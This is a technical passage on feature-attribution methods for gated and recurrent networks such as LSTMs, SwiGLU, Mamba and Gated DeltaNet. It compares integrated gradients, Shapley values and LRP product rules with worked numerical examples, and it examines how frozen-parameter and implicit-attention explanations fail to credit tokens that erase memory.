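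Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive this rule and count it as an advantage. They compare it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the output. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with both inputs equal to 2 and a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split intuitively incorrect, since $x_1$ contributes much more to the product.

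That intuition depends on how someone chose to record the input. If the data contained $u=x_1^2$ in place of $x_1$, a network computing $u\,x_2$ would make the same predictions, but integrated gradients would split the credit equally. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit in both cases. Replacing a length with an area can therefore change the explanation from integrated gradients, and it isn't obvious that the change is an improvement.

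The exponent rule also explains the scores of a sigmoid gate in the previous section. Near a zero baseline the gated signal expands as

$$
\sigma(g)\,s = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{g\,s}{4} - \frac{g^3s}{48} + \dots
$$

Integrated gradients assigns all of the first term, $s/2$, to the signal, splits the second equally, and assigns three quarters of the third to the gate. With $g=s=1$, the signal gets 0.620 and the gate 0.111. Most of this difference comes from the $s/2$ term, which is present because the gate is half open at a zero baseline.

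Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that follows the exponent rule, treats the functions in a sum separately, and behaves continuously under Taylor approximation. The proof requires the Taylor series to converge, and the sigmoid's series around zero converges only for $|g|<\pi$. The uniqueness result therefore does not cover strongly saturated gates, although the integrated gradients formula still works there.

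### SiLU as a gate on its own input

SiLU is itself a product, $a\,\sigma(a)$, in which the number $a$ is the signal and $\sigma(a)$ is the gate. Gradient × input overcounts it for the same reason as before:

$$
a\,\frac{d}{da}\big[a\,\sigma(a)\big] = a\,\sigma(a) + \sigma'(a)\,a^2 .
$$

The first term on the right is the output, and the second is the excess. At $a=2$, the output is 1.762 and the excess is 0.420, so gradient × input gives 2.182, which is 24 percent more than the output. For positive $a$, the excess is at most 28 percent of the output.

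The error is worse for negative inputs, because the output is negative while the excess stays positive. At $a=-2$, the output is −0.238 but gradient × input gives +0.182. At $a=-8$, the score also has the wrong sign and is seven times as large as the output in magnitude, though both numbers are small.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair this by freezing the inner gate:

$$
y = a\,[\sigma(a)]_{\text{const}} .
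$$

The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass the derivative is $\sigma(a)$, so gradient × input equals $a\,\sigma(a)$, which is 1.762 at $a=2$ and −0.238 at $a=-2$.

In LRP, the same repair is called the identity rule, which passes all of an activation's relevance to its single input. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is the only possible choice, since a function with one input has no other input to receive the relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers used no rule in the MLP blocks. Freezing is now common in those blocks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) searches for the neurons behind a grammatical behaviour in the Pythia language models, and replaces each GELU, a smooth activation much like SiLU, with a "local linear gate"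 before scoring the neurons.

The repaired gradient agrees with integrated gradients from zero when a unit has no bias, but the two differ when it has one. Suppose an input of 4 and a bias of −2 give $a=2$. With freezing and the proportional rule for sums, the input gets 3.52 and the bias gets −1.76. Integrated gradients gives the input 2.00, because its path starts at $a=-2$, where the output is −0.24. Both sets of scores are consistent, but LRP explains the output itself, while integrated gradients explains the change in output from the baseline.

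In a SwiGLU block, freezing the sigmoid still leaves a product of two linear functions, $[\sigma(W_1x)]_{\text{const}}\odot(W_1x)\odot(W_2x)$. This has degree 2, so the overcount remains. Take a single unit with $W_1x=2$ and $W_2x=3$, both computed from one input without a bias:

| Method | Score of the input |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 11.83 |
| The same with the sigmoid frozen | 10.57 |
| The same with the sigmoid frozen and the product's gradient halved | 5.28 |
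| Output of the unit | 5.28 |

The half rule halves the gradient of a product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement it for Mamba's output gate by treating half of the product as a constant, $y=\tfrac12 z_Az_B+\tfrac12[z_Az_B]_{\text{const}}$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defends the rule for its completeness, since the scores sum correctly after a single backward pass, while integrated gradients needs many.

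### Rules for passing relevance through a product

Correcting the total does not determine how much each factor should get. LRP has to divide relevance at every gate, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so. For $y=\sigma(g)\,s$ with relevance $R$, the table below shows the gate's share of $R$ under each rule that Arras and colleagues compared in 2019. The signal gets the rest. The numerical columns assume $s=1$.

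| Rule | Gate's share | $g=8$ | $g=80$ | $g=0$ | $g=-8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | $g/(g+s)$ | 0.889 | 0.988 | 0 | 1.143 |
| Absolute-value | $\lvert g\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | 0.889 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Half | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. The proportional rule uses a formula for sums, where comparing the terms makes sense. Applied to a gated product, it compares the gate's pre-activation with the signal as if they had the same unit. It can assign the gate more than the total relevance, and it divides by zero at $g=-1$. Taking absolute values prevents both failures, but the units still do not match. Under either rule, a half-open gate gets no credit, and a saturated open gate gets more credit as its pre-activation grows,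 even though its effect on the output has stopped growing.

Signal-take-all has a more serious derivation. Arras and colleagues base it on deep Taylor decomposition, which treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the unit's inputs. The method looks for a nearby root point, where that function is zero, and expands the function around it. The first-order term for each input is that input's share. For a standard LSTM gate the function is

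$$
\hat R(z_g,z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c ,
$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the function match the actual relevance. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where $z_s=0$. The nearest root is therefore $(z_g,0)$, with the gate unchanged. Expanding there gives

$$
R_g = \sigma'(z_g)\tanh(0)\,c\,(z_g-z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = \sigma(z_g)\tanh'(0)\,c\,z_s = \sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c .
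$$

The gate receives no credit at this root or any other, because $\tanh(0)$ is zero. The signal's first-order term contains $z_s$ where the output contains $\tanh(z_s)$, so at $z_s=2$ the term is about twice the output. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that it disappears if the signal passes through a ReLU or no activation function.

The derivation does not apply to SwiGLU. SiLU is zero at $g=0$, so the product $\text{SiLU}(g)\,s$ has roots where either the gate or the signal is zero. The nearest root is found by setting whichever of $g$ and $s$ is closer to zero to zero. If $g=1$ and $s=3$, the nearest root is $(0,3)$, and by the same argument the gate gets all the first-order credit. Doubling every gate weight and halving every signal weight could change which root is nearest, so the nearest root is a poor guide to credit for SiLU gates.

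Achtibat and colleagues derive a more general rule for a product of $N$ factors. Their uniform rule gives each factor $R/N$, which for two factors is the half rule. Their first derivation is a Taylor expansion at the actual input. Each derivative times its factor equals the whole product $f$, so the linear terms add up to $Nf$ and a remainder of $-(N-1)f$ has to correct them. Spreading that remainder evenly leaves each factor with

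$$
f - \frac{(N-1)f}{N} = \frac{f}{N}.
$$

Their other derivation uses the Shapley value. If all factors start at zero and are set to their actual values one at a time, the product stays at zero until the last factor is set, so that factor gets all the credit. Each factor is last in an equal number of orders, so each gets $1/N$ of the credit on average. The same paper proves that applying LRP's basic rule for sums to each factor of a matrix product in turn produces twice as much relevance as it receives.

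The Shapley argument is sound, but it depends on a reference gate value of zero, a fully closed gate. If the reference value is $\gamma$ and the reference signal is zero, the gate's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(\sigma(g)-\gamma)\,s$. For $g=8$ and $s=1$, the gate gets 0.50 when the reference gate is closed, 0.25 when it is half open, and almost nothing when it is fully open. The half rule fixes the reference as a closed gate, so the user does not choose a baseline.

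Giving a sigmoid gate half the credit also causes a problem when relevance passes from the gate's value to its pre-activation. Achtibat and colleagues warn that the identity rule can become unstable for functions that are not zero at zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. Suppose a pre-activation of 0.01 is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −2.99, and the gate has a relevance of 0.25. The proportional rule for sums then gives the contributions relevances of 75 and −74.75. Achtibat and colleagues observed this kind of growth in the softmax that produces attention weights. In LLaMA 2-7B, the identity rule produced relevances up to about $10^{15}$ in size, compared with a range of −4 to 4 under their own rule.

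Their own rule for softmax uses the local gradient, which avoids the explosion but brings saturation back. For a sigmoid gate at $g=8$, it would pass on only 0.3 percent of the gate's relevance, and a constant term would absorb the rest. SiLU maps zero to zero, so the identity rule is safe for it. The half rule therefore suits SwiGLU and Mamba's output gate better than it suits an LSTM.

### Gates as control and gates as information

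*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced signal-take-all and justified it without a Taylor expansion. In the forward pass, the gate already controls how much of the signal reaches the next layer. Its value therefore affects how much relevance comes back to the product, even if the gate keeps none.

For example, suppose a unit adds two gated signals, $0.9\times2$ and $0.1\times2$. The sum is 2, and the rule for sums gives the products relevances of 1.8 and 0.2. Signal-take-all then assigns each product's relevance to its signal, so the two signals get very different scores although both equal 2. The gates affect these scores through the size of the products but receive no relevance themselves. Arras and colleagues added in 2019 that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be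 information themselves.

Signal-take-all gives a fair account of where content comes from, but it leaves out why the content got through, which is sometimes what one wants to know. In the small memory from the first section, it assigns the entire final state of 0.009 to the values of the first two tokens. The reset marker gets zero, although the state would have been 0.489 without it. The scores satisfy conservation exactly, so checking conservation does not reveal this omission.

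In some architectures, the distinction between signal and gate is hard to defend. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) explains a model that multiplies a signal branch by a gate branch to form an attention weight for each brain image. It argues that signal-take-all ignores the gate branch's contribution to that weight, so it divides the relevance between both branches. It also rejects the absolute-value rule because the two pre-activations have no bounded scale on which to compare them.

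The objection applies even more clearly to SwiGLU. Where its SiLU is nearly linear, swapping the names "gate" and "signal" would barely change the computation, but it would move all the credit from one branch to the other. This matters a lot for scores of features or earlier components, which may feed only one branch, but less for scores of whole tokens, because both branches read the same token.

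Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use both views in one method. They freeze the parameters that control Mamba's state, which amounts to signal-take-all, and apply the half rule to the gate on the layer's output. They also considered freezing the output gate, but argue that the half rule stays closer to the gradient's direction. They ruled out freezing the other factor in that product because it carries information from distant tokens. Deletion tests support the half rule for Mamba's output gate, but support signal-take-all over the half rule for LSTMs.

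Integrated gradients can help explain why the better rule might differ between architectures. If one factor grows along the path like $\alpha^p$ and the other like $\alpha^q$, their shares of the credit are $p/(p+q)$ and $q/(p+q)$. A sigmoid gate that opens early stays almost constant afterwards, so its exponent is close to 0 and nearly all the credit goes to the signal. A wide-open SiLU gate grows almost linearly, as the signal does, so each gets about half. In the SwiGLU unit above, with $a=2$, integrated gradients gives the gate 56 percent.

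Signal-take-all and the half rule are therefore rough approximations to integrated gradients for two kinds of gate, which may partly explain where each does well. But approximating integrated gradients doesn't make either rule correct, because integrated gradients underrates an open sigmoid gate, as the previous section described.

### The same product in a different order

A product of three numbers does not depend on the order of multiplication, but a rule that works one multiplication at a time may. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, apply equal splitting to $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$ and $x_3=4$, whose product is 24:

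| Computation or method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function but get different attributions, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. The half rule gives the factor multiplied last as much credit as the other two combined. Integrated gradients gives $x_1x_2$ two thirds of the credit because $x_1x_2$ has degree 2 and $x_3$ has degree 1. The half rule agrees with integrated gradients only when both factors have the same degree. AttnLRP's uniform rule would also give each factor a third if it split the credit among all three at once, so the violation comes from applying it in two steps.

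The effect is severe in long chains. If a memory multiplies a stored value by ten forget gates in turn, and each gate gets half of the relevance that reaches it, the stored value keeps $1/1024$ of the relevance. An equal division among all eleven factors would give it $1/11$. The stored value's share is still $1/1024$ if every forget gate equals 1 and so leaves the value unchanged.

The same objection applies to SwiGLU if the half rule also covers the multiplication inside SiLU. The gate projection $a$ gets half of the relevance in total if the product is computed as $(\sigma(a)\,a)\,s$, but three quarters if it is computed as $\sigma(a)\,(a\,s)$, because all of the sigmoid's share flows back to $a$. Freezing the sigmoid removes this ambiguity, since $a$ and $s$ then get half each in either order.

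*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You and colleagues, also tests the violation on two attention networks without softmax, trained on small images of handwritten digits. With queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, one computes $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. They share their weights and classify 85 percent of the images correctly. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients and occlusion each gave identical scores for both. Recurrent layers that store associations between keys and values also use the second order, combining keys and values before applying a query.

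Integrated gradients passed the invariance test, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with occlusion, the paper's other standard. AttnLRP's correlations with occlusion were 0.07 and −0.07 on the two networks. Occlusion is a questionable standard for how to divide a product, since it credits every factor with the whole. Still, the negative correlation means that integrated gradients tended to rank pixels in the opposite order to the measured effects of removing them.

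The evidence comes from a three-number example and one small model. In ordinary attention, softmax separates the two multiplications, so they cannot be reordered to repeat the test directly. You et al. suggest canonization as a remedy, which means converting equivalent networks to one standard form before applying the rules. This is easy for a plain chain of products, because all the factors can be collected and the credit divided once by their number. In a deep network with sums between the products, a full expansion would soon have too many terms.

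Later defences of the half rule do not answer the objection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* relies on completeness, but both orders of multiplication satisfy completeness, since the scores 6, 6 and 12 and the scores 12, 6 and 6 both sum to 24. A user who accepts that the scores depend on the order of multiplication has to report that order with them.

A method can also leave the product undivided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a synergy for every group of inputs, the part of the output that the group produces together and no smaller group produces. For one sigmoid gate with a zero baseline, the signal's synergy is $s/2$, the gate's is 0, and the pair's is $(\sigma(g)-\tfrac12)\,s$. With $s=1$, the signal and the pair each get about 0.5 at both $g=8$ and $g=80$. At $g=-8$, the pair gets about −0.5, which cancels the signal's 0.5 and shows that the gate is blocking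 the signal.

These scores depend only on the end points of the path, so saturation does not shrink them, though they still depend on the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that no other way of scoring all groups satisfies completeness and three other modest conditions. The drawback is that the number of groups doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at twenty inputs.

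## What changes when the input controls the memory

A gate multiplies a signal once, but a recurrent memory multiplies its contents again at every step. In a selective state-space model, each token also sets the factors for its own step. Unrolling the update, as the first section did for four tokens, gives in general:

$$
y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}A_k\Big)B_j\,x_j .
$$

$B_j$ sets how strongly the content $x_j$ of token $j$ enters the memory, and $C_t$ sets how the memory contributes to the output. Each $A_k$ in between is a forget factor, the fraction of the old memory kept at token $k$. A product of these forget factors therefore scales an early input's contribution to the output.

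### When old inputs fade

After 100 steps, only 0.003 percent of the content is left if every forget factor is 0.9, compared with 37 percent if every factor is 0.99. The content halves about every 7 steps in the first case and every 69 steps in the second, so a small difference in the factors determines whether the start of a text still matters.

The gradient along this route shrinks by the same product. With the forget factors held fixed at their actual values, the output is linear in $x_j$, so the gradient is exact at any distance and a tiny score correctly reflects how little of the token's content survived.

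Models sometimes behave in line with this. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, asked Mamba-2 models to name the three most frequent made-up words in a passage. The models struggled, and the weight they gave to repeated words decayed over time, which may explain the miscounting. But fading is not total in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained the next-word predictions of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on 127 long documents. The most relevant tokens were mostly the last few, but some were spread across the context. When the model predicted 1972 as an album's release date, the explanation highlighted earlier dates in the text.

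The fading is an artefact when the early token has its effect through a path that the method ignores. Suppose a lower layer stores the fact, taken from the first token, that a text is in French, and an upper layer uses this at token 100 to determine what to write into its own memory. The first token's content may have faded from the upper layer's state, but changing that token would still change what the upper layer writes. A method that treats the write factor as a constant misses this influence.

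The half rule can also make an early token's influence seem to fade when it doesn't, as in the previous section's chain of ten forget gates. Replacing the early token and running the model again tests this directly. If the output changes a lot but the token's score is close to zero, the method has missed some of that token's influence.

### The extra term and how freezing removes it

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for where gradient × input stops conserving relevance in Mamba's state update. They compared the total relevance of the current input $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$ with that of the quantities computed from them, which are the new state $h_t$ and the previous output $y_{t-1}$ (read from $h_{t-1}$). If relevance is conserved, the two totals are equal.

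They write $\theta_t=(A_t,B_t,C_{t-1})$ for the parameters involved and $f$ for the output they want to explain. With $R(q)$ as the gradient × input score of a quantity $q$, their Proposition 4.2 states that

$$
\underbrace{R(h_{t-1})+R(x_t)}_{\text{what goes in}}
=\underbrace{R(y_{t-1})+R(h_t)}_{\text{what comes out}}
+E_t ,
$$

where the extra term is

$$
E_t=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_t}\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial x_t}\,x_t+\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,h_{t-1}\Big).
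$$

The first two groups would match if the parameters were constants. The new state is the sum $A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$, so multiplying each term by the gradient with respect to $h_t$ and adding the results gives exactly $R(h_t)$. The same argument applies to the output $y_{t-1}=C_{t-1}h_{t-1}$.

The extra term arises because each token also sets the layer's forget, write and read factors. The first part of the term is the effect of $x_t$ on the forget factor $A_t$ and the write factor $B_t$, and the second is the effect of $h_{t-1}$ on the read factor $C_{t-1}$. In Mamba, $C_{t-1}$ depends on the token $x_{t-1}$ and not on the state, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues add a copy of that token to the state for the proof, which doesn't change the layer's output. Both parts are zero in a state-space layer with fixed matrices.

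Their remedy is to freeze the parameters:

$$
h_t=[A_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_{t-1}+[B_t]_{\text{const}}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=[C_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_t .
$$

The forward pass still computes the parameters from the text. The backward pass treats the layer as an ordinary state-space layer that happens to have those values, so the extra term disappears. The whole method then needs only a few changes to the forward code. Here `stop` returns its argument unchanged but lets no gradient through:

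```
silu(a) = a * stop(sigmoid(a))

for each Mamba block with input u:
    x       = silu(convolution(linear(u)))
    A, B, C = stop(parameters computed from x)
    h       = 0
    for each token t:
        h    = A[t] * h + B[t] * x[t]
        y[t] = C[t] * h
    p       = y * silu(linear(u))
    output  = linear(0.5 * p + 0.5 * stop(p))

run the model and compute the gradient of f for each token's embedding
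score of a token = sum over its embedding of (value * gradient)
```

The line with the two halves applies the half rule at Mamba's output gate. The normalization layers also need their divisor frozen. An explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as gradient × input.

### What freezing leaves out

Suppose a memory reads three tokens. Token 1 writes 1. Token 2 writes nothing but sets the forget factor to 0.02. Token 3 sets the forget factor to 1 and writes 0.5. The output is the final state, $0.02\times1+0.5=0.52$.

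The frozen method starts with a relevance of 0.52 at the final state and divides it in proportion to the two parts of the sum. Token 3 gets 0.5, and 0.02 goes back to the state after token 2. Token 2 added nothing to that state, so the whole 0.02 passes on to token 1. The scores of 0.02, 0 and 0.5 correctly add up to 0.52, but token 2 scores 0 even though the output would have been 1.5 without its erasure.

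To compare other methods, suppose token 2 carries a marker $r=1$ and the forget factor is $e^{-3.91r}$, which is 0.02 at $r=1$ and 1 at $r=0$. With zero baselines, the scores are:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
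| Occlusion | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.50 | −0.46 |

The −0.08 in the second row is the extra term of Proposition 4.2. It violates conservation, but it is also the only part of gradient × input that reflects the erasure. It is small because the exponential is almost flat here. For a general exponent $\Delta$ in place of 3.91, the extra term is $-\Delta e^{-\Delta}$, while the erasure changes the output by $-(1-e^{-\Delta})$. The extra term is largest in magnitude at $\Delta=1$ and shrinks towards zero as the erasure becomes complete. Freezing therefore discards a signal that was already poor for near-complete erasures, where it mattered most. In a deep model, many such terms add up to noise, and removing them gave better results in the deletion tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

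In a real Mamba model, a token rarely erases memory without writing to it. The step size $\Delta_t$ multiplies the write factor and also sets the decay, so a token that clears the memory also writes its own content strongly, unless that content or its other write factor is small. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) describes the input and forget gates of Mamba-2 as tied for this reason. The frozen method scores such a token only for what it wrote, so the token may get a high score that doesn't account for the erasure.

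*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a small example in which the decay determines the answer. Three tokens write answers into a memory. When the memory only adds up the writes, it returns "No" to all three queries. With Mamba-2's update and a forget factor of ¼ at the second token, the stored "No" drops to a quarter of its strength and the memory returns "Yes" to all three. Frozen scores would show what the second token wrote but not how it weakened the "No".

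Frozen scores are therefore little help to a user who wants to know why a model ignored the first half of a document.

### Splitting an LSTM's state as it runs

The methods so far pass credit backward from the output. Another family carries separate contributions forward with the computation. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, did this for LSTMs with a method called contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, which may be a single word. At every step the method splits the state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$ into two parts:

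$$
c_t=\beta^c_t+\gamma^c_t,\qquad h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t .
$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts involve something outside it. After the last word, the final linear layer turns $\beta$ into the phrase's score.

Each gate is hard to decompose because it applies a sigmoid to a sum of the current word, the earlier output and a bias, and a sigmoid of a sum isn't a sum of sigmoids. Contextual decomposition applies the Shapley idea from the previous section inside the gate. It adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over the possible orders. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when the bias always came first. With a bias $b$ and one word contributing $u$, the bias's part of the gate is then $\sigma(b)$ and the word's part is $\sigma(u+b)-\sigma(b)$.

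Now that the gate is a sum, its product with the old state expands into separate terms. When the phrase supplies the content, a term goes to $\beta$ if the phrase or the bias supplies that part of the gate, and to $\gamma$ if an outside word does. Contextual decomposition treats the input gate similarly but does not split the output gate, because Murdoch and colleagues found that doing so did not improve the results.

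In the erasure example, suppose the bias alone keeps the forget gate close to 1, so that token 2's part of the gate is about −0.98, and ignore the tanh and the output gate. Scored alone, token 1 keeps almost its full content of 1, because token 2's erasure involves a word outside the phrase and is assigned to $\gamma$. Scored alone, token 2 gets zero, because its part of the forget gate multiplies the phrase's share of the old state, which is zero when the phrase has just begun. The single-word scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to what the output would have been without the erasure.

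Scoring tokens 1 and 2 together as one phrase gives 0.02, because both the content and the eraser are now inside it. Subtracting their separate scores leaves

$$
0.02-1-0=-0.98,
$$

which is the full effect of the erasure. So contextual decomposition can credit a token for causing forgetting, but only as an interaction with the content it erased. Murdoch and colleagues used the same subtraction to study negation. They scored a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negating word and of the words it negates. The result clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative.

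The main drawback is the number of candidates. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, so the user needs some idea of which words interact. The scores are also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that words combine nonlinearly, so no split of this kind gives the exact effect of one word. It also notes that the choice to assign interactions to the part outside the phrase is a source of error.

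### Implicit attention matrices

A selective state-space layer allows a simpler forward split than an LSTM, because its update is linear in the state. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, read the unrolled recurrence as a table of weights, with one row for each output and one column for each input:

$$
\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Big)B_j .
$$

They call this table an implicit attention matrix. As in ordinary attention, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the inputs up to $i$, and the weights depend on the text. Unlike softmax weights, they need not be positive or sum to one. Mamba also has many more of these matrices than a transformer, because each channel has its own. A small image version of Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads. Each channel's matrix is itself a sum over the entries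 of that channel's state.

Ali and colleagues turn the matrices into explanations in two ways. The first method averages them over the channels, adds the identity matrix to represent the path that skips each layer, and multiplies the results across layers. The second also uses gradients of each block's output for the chosen class, so the map depends on what the model predicted. According to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, both methods produce maps without negative scores, so neither could show an erasure as a negative contribution.

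A more basic limitation of the matrix is that a token's erasing doesn't affect its own weight. Token 2's forget factor $A_2$ shrinks the weight in token 1's column but never appears in token 2's column. In the erasure example, suppose each token has a write factor of 1 and their contents are 1, 0 and 0.5. The last row of the matrix is then 0.02, 1 and 1. The eraser's weight is fifty times token 1's, but it comes only from the write factor and would be the same if the token had erased nothing. The eraser's content is zero, so it contributes nothing. In Mamba, a large step size increases both erasure and the write factor, so an eraser may stand out in the map because of its write factor rather than its erasing.

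The formula does contain the information needed to find the eraser. Since $A_k=\exp(\Delta_kA)$, Ali and colleagues can write the product as one exponential:

$$
\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k=\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big).
$$

The step sizes add up in the exponent, so a user can compare them to see which tokens caused a given input to fade. The user can also set one step size to zero and recompute the weight, which in the example raises token 1's weight from 0.02 to 1. This weight describes only one channel of one layer and doesn't measure the token's effect on the model's output.

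The matrix of Ali and colleagues covers only the state update. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended it to most of the Mamba block:

$$
H=G\,\alpha\,Z\,M .
$$

From right to left, $M$ is the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, $Z$ holds the sigmoids inside the SiLU that follows, $\alpha$ is the earlier matrix, and $G$ holds the values of the output gate. For Mamba-2, they multiply by one more matrix, which holds the scaling of a normalization layer. They leave out biases and the linear layers that do not mix tokens. In their ablation on image segmentation, the convolution mattered most and the SiLU hardly mattered.

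The method holds all of these factors at their values for the actual input, so it gives no credit to forgetting or to the output gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give the output gate half. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for other recurrent designs, including Griffin and RWKV. In the version of RWKV they treat, the decay is the same for every text, but the weights share a denominator. A later token with a large key raises the denominator and shrinks the share of every earlier token, and holding the matrix fixed hides that influence too.

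### Contributions as vectors

LaTIM, the method of Pitorro and Treviso, also starts from the implicit attention matrix, but it keeps a whole vector for each pair of tokens. The vector $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of a block's output at position $i$ that came from token $j$. To compute it, the method multiplies token $j$'s part of the memory readout by the output gate at position $i$ and then applies the block's final linear layer. It reduces the vector to a number only at the end. It can take the vector's length, measure how much closer the vector is to the block's output than the zero vector is, or get a signed score by projecting the vector onto the word the model predicts.

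The vectors should add up to the block's output, but the SiLU after the convolution makes this difficult. It acts on a sum over several neighbouring tokens, and LaTIM needs a separate part for each. Pitorro and Treviso approximate it by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. They also tried Taylor expansions, but the separate SiLUs had the smallest error in every layer. If two tokens contribute 1 each, the true value is 1.76 and the approximation is 1.46. The error is larger when contributions cancel. For 2 and −2, the true value is 0, but the approximation is 1.52.

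Freezing the sigmoid, as the two previous methods do, would give an exact split without any retraining:

$$
\text{SiLU}(a+b)=a\,[\sigma(a+b)]_{\text{const}}+b\,[\sigma(a+b)]_{\text{const}} .
$$

For 2 and −2 this gives 1 and −1. Pitorro and Treviso instead get an exact split by removing the activation from the network, which requires retraining. It's not obvious which approximation explains the model better, since the frozen version also doesn't show how each token changes the sigmoid.

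LaTIM covers Mamba-2 by treating the extra normalization layer as a fixed linear map. It also fixes the output gate and the forget, write and read factors. In the erasure example, its three contributions are therefore 0.02, 0 and 0.5, the same as those from the frozen backward pass. Keeping the contributions as vectors shows in more detail what each token added, but it does not help explain a token whose role was to remove something.

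### Giving credit to the controls

Two methods from late 2026 do give the controlling quantities credit. Both compare the actual run with a reference run and divide the difference in output. Suppose a forget factor $a$ multiplies an old state $h$, and let $\Delta a$ and $\Delta h$ be their differences from the reference values $a^0$ and $h^0$. The change in the product is

$$
\Delta(ah)=\underbrace{\big(a^0+\tfrac12\Delta a\big)\Delta h}_{\text{credit for the stored content}}+\underbrace{\big(h^0+\tfrac12\Delta h\big)\Delta a}_{\text{credit for the forget factor}} .
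$$

With a reference that has an empty memory and a forget factor of 1, the scores in the erasure example are 0.51 for token 1, −0.49 for token 2 and 0.5 for token 3, which add up to 0.52. Token 2, the eraser, now has a large negative score that does not shrink as the erasure becomes complete.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) applies this rule to VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions. It extends the rule to the product of step size, write factor and content by splitting any term in which several factors change together equally among those factors. The step size gets credit both for what the layer writes and for what it forgets. The paper reports separate totals for content and for selection (the step size and the write and read factors). In the smaller model, the content total was positive in all 14 blocks and the selection total was negative in nine.

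They tested variations of the rule. Multiplying the three factors in different orders had little effect here, although it changed the scores a lot in the previous section's toy example. The resulting maps had rank correlations of at least 0.99 with the main one. The value used for the forget factor that carries credit back in time mattered far more. Using its actual value instead of the average of the actual and reference values gave a correlation of 0.94, and using its reference value gave 0.54. All these versions conserve the total exactly.

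The evidence that the selection scores are right is weak. Kakati and Puhan reset the selection parameters of each block to their reference values and measured the change in output. With noise images as references, the rank correlation between that change and the scores was −0.09. A correlation near zero gives little reason to trust the size of the scores, although perfect agreement was unlikely because resetting a parameter and dividing credit for it are different operations. The tested models also have no output gate and only one state entry per channel, so the results may not carry over to Mamba language models.

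The second method handles the Gated DeltaNet layers found in many current language models. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that, apart from the general decay, a token in these layers multiplies the part of the memory that lies along its key by $1-\beta$ and leaves everything at right angles to the key intact. For example, if $\beta=0.98$, both keys have length 1 and there is no general decay, reading an old key after a new token arrives returns 2 percent of the old value when the two keys are the same, 75.5 percent when their overlap is 0.5, and all of it when they are at right angles. The unrolled recurrence becomes a product of matrices, so no single forget factor describes how much of an early token remains.

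Overwriting also makes it less clear which attribution is correct. Suppose a token with $\beta=1$ stores the value 1 under a key that already held 1. With frozen parameters, the new token gets all the credit and the old one gets none. But removing either token leaves the stored value at 1. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate gates for erasing and writing, so a token could clear a key while writing little, much as token 2 does in the erasure example.

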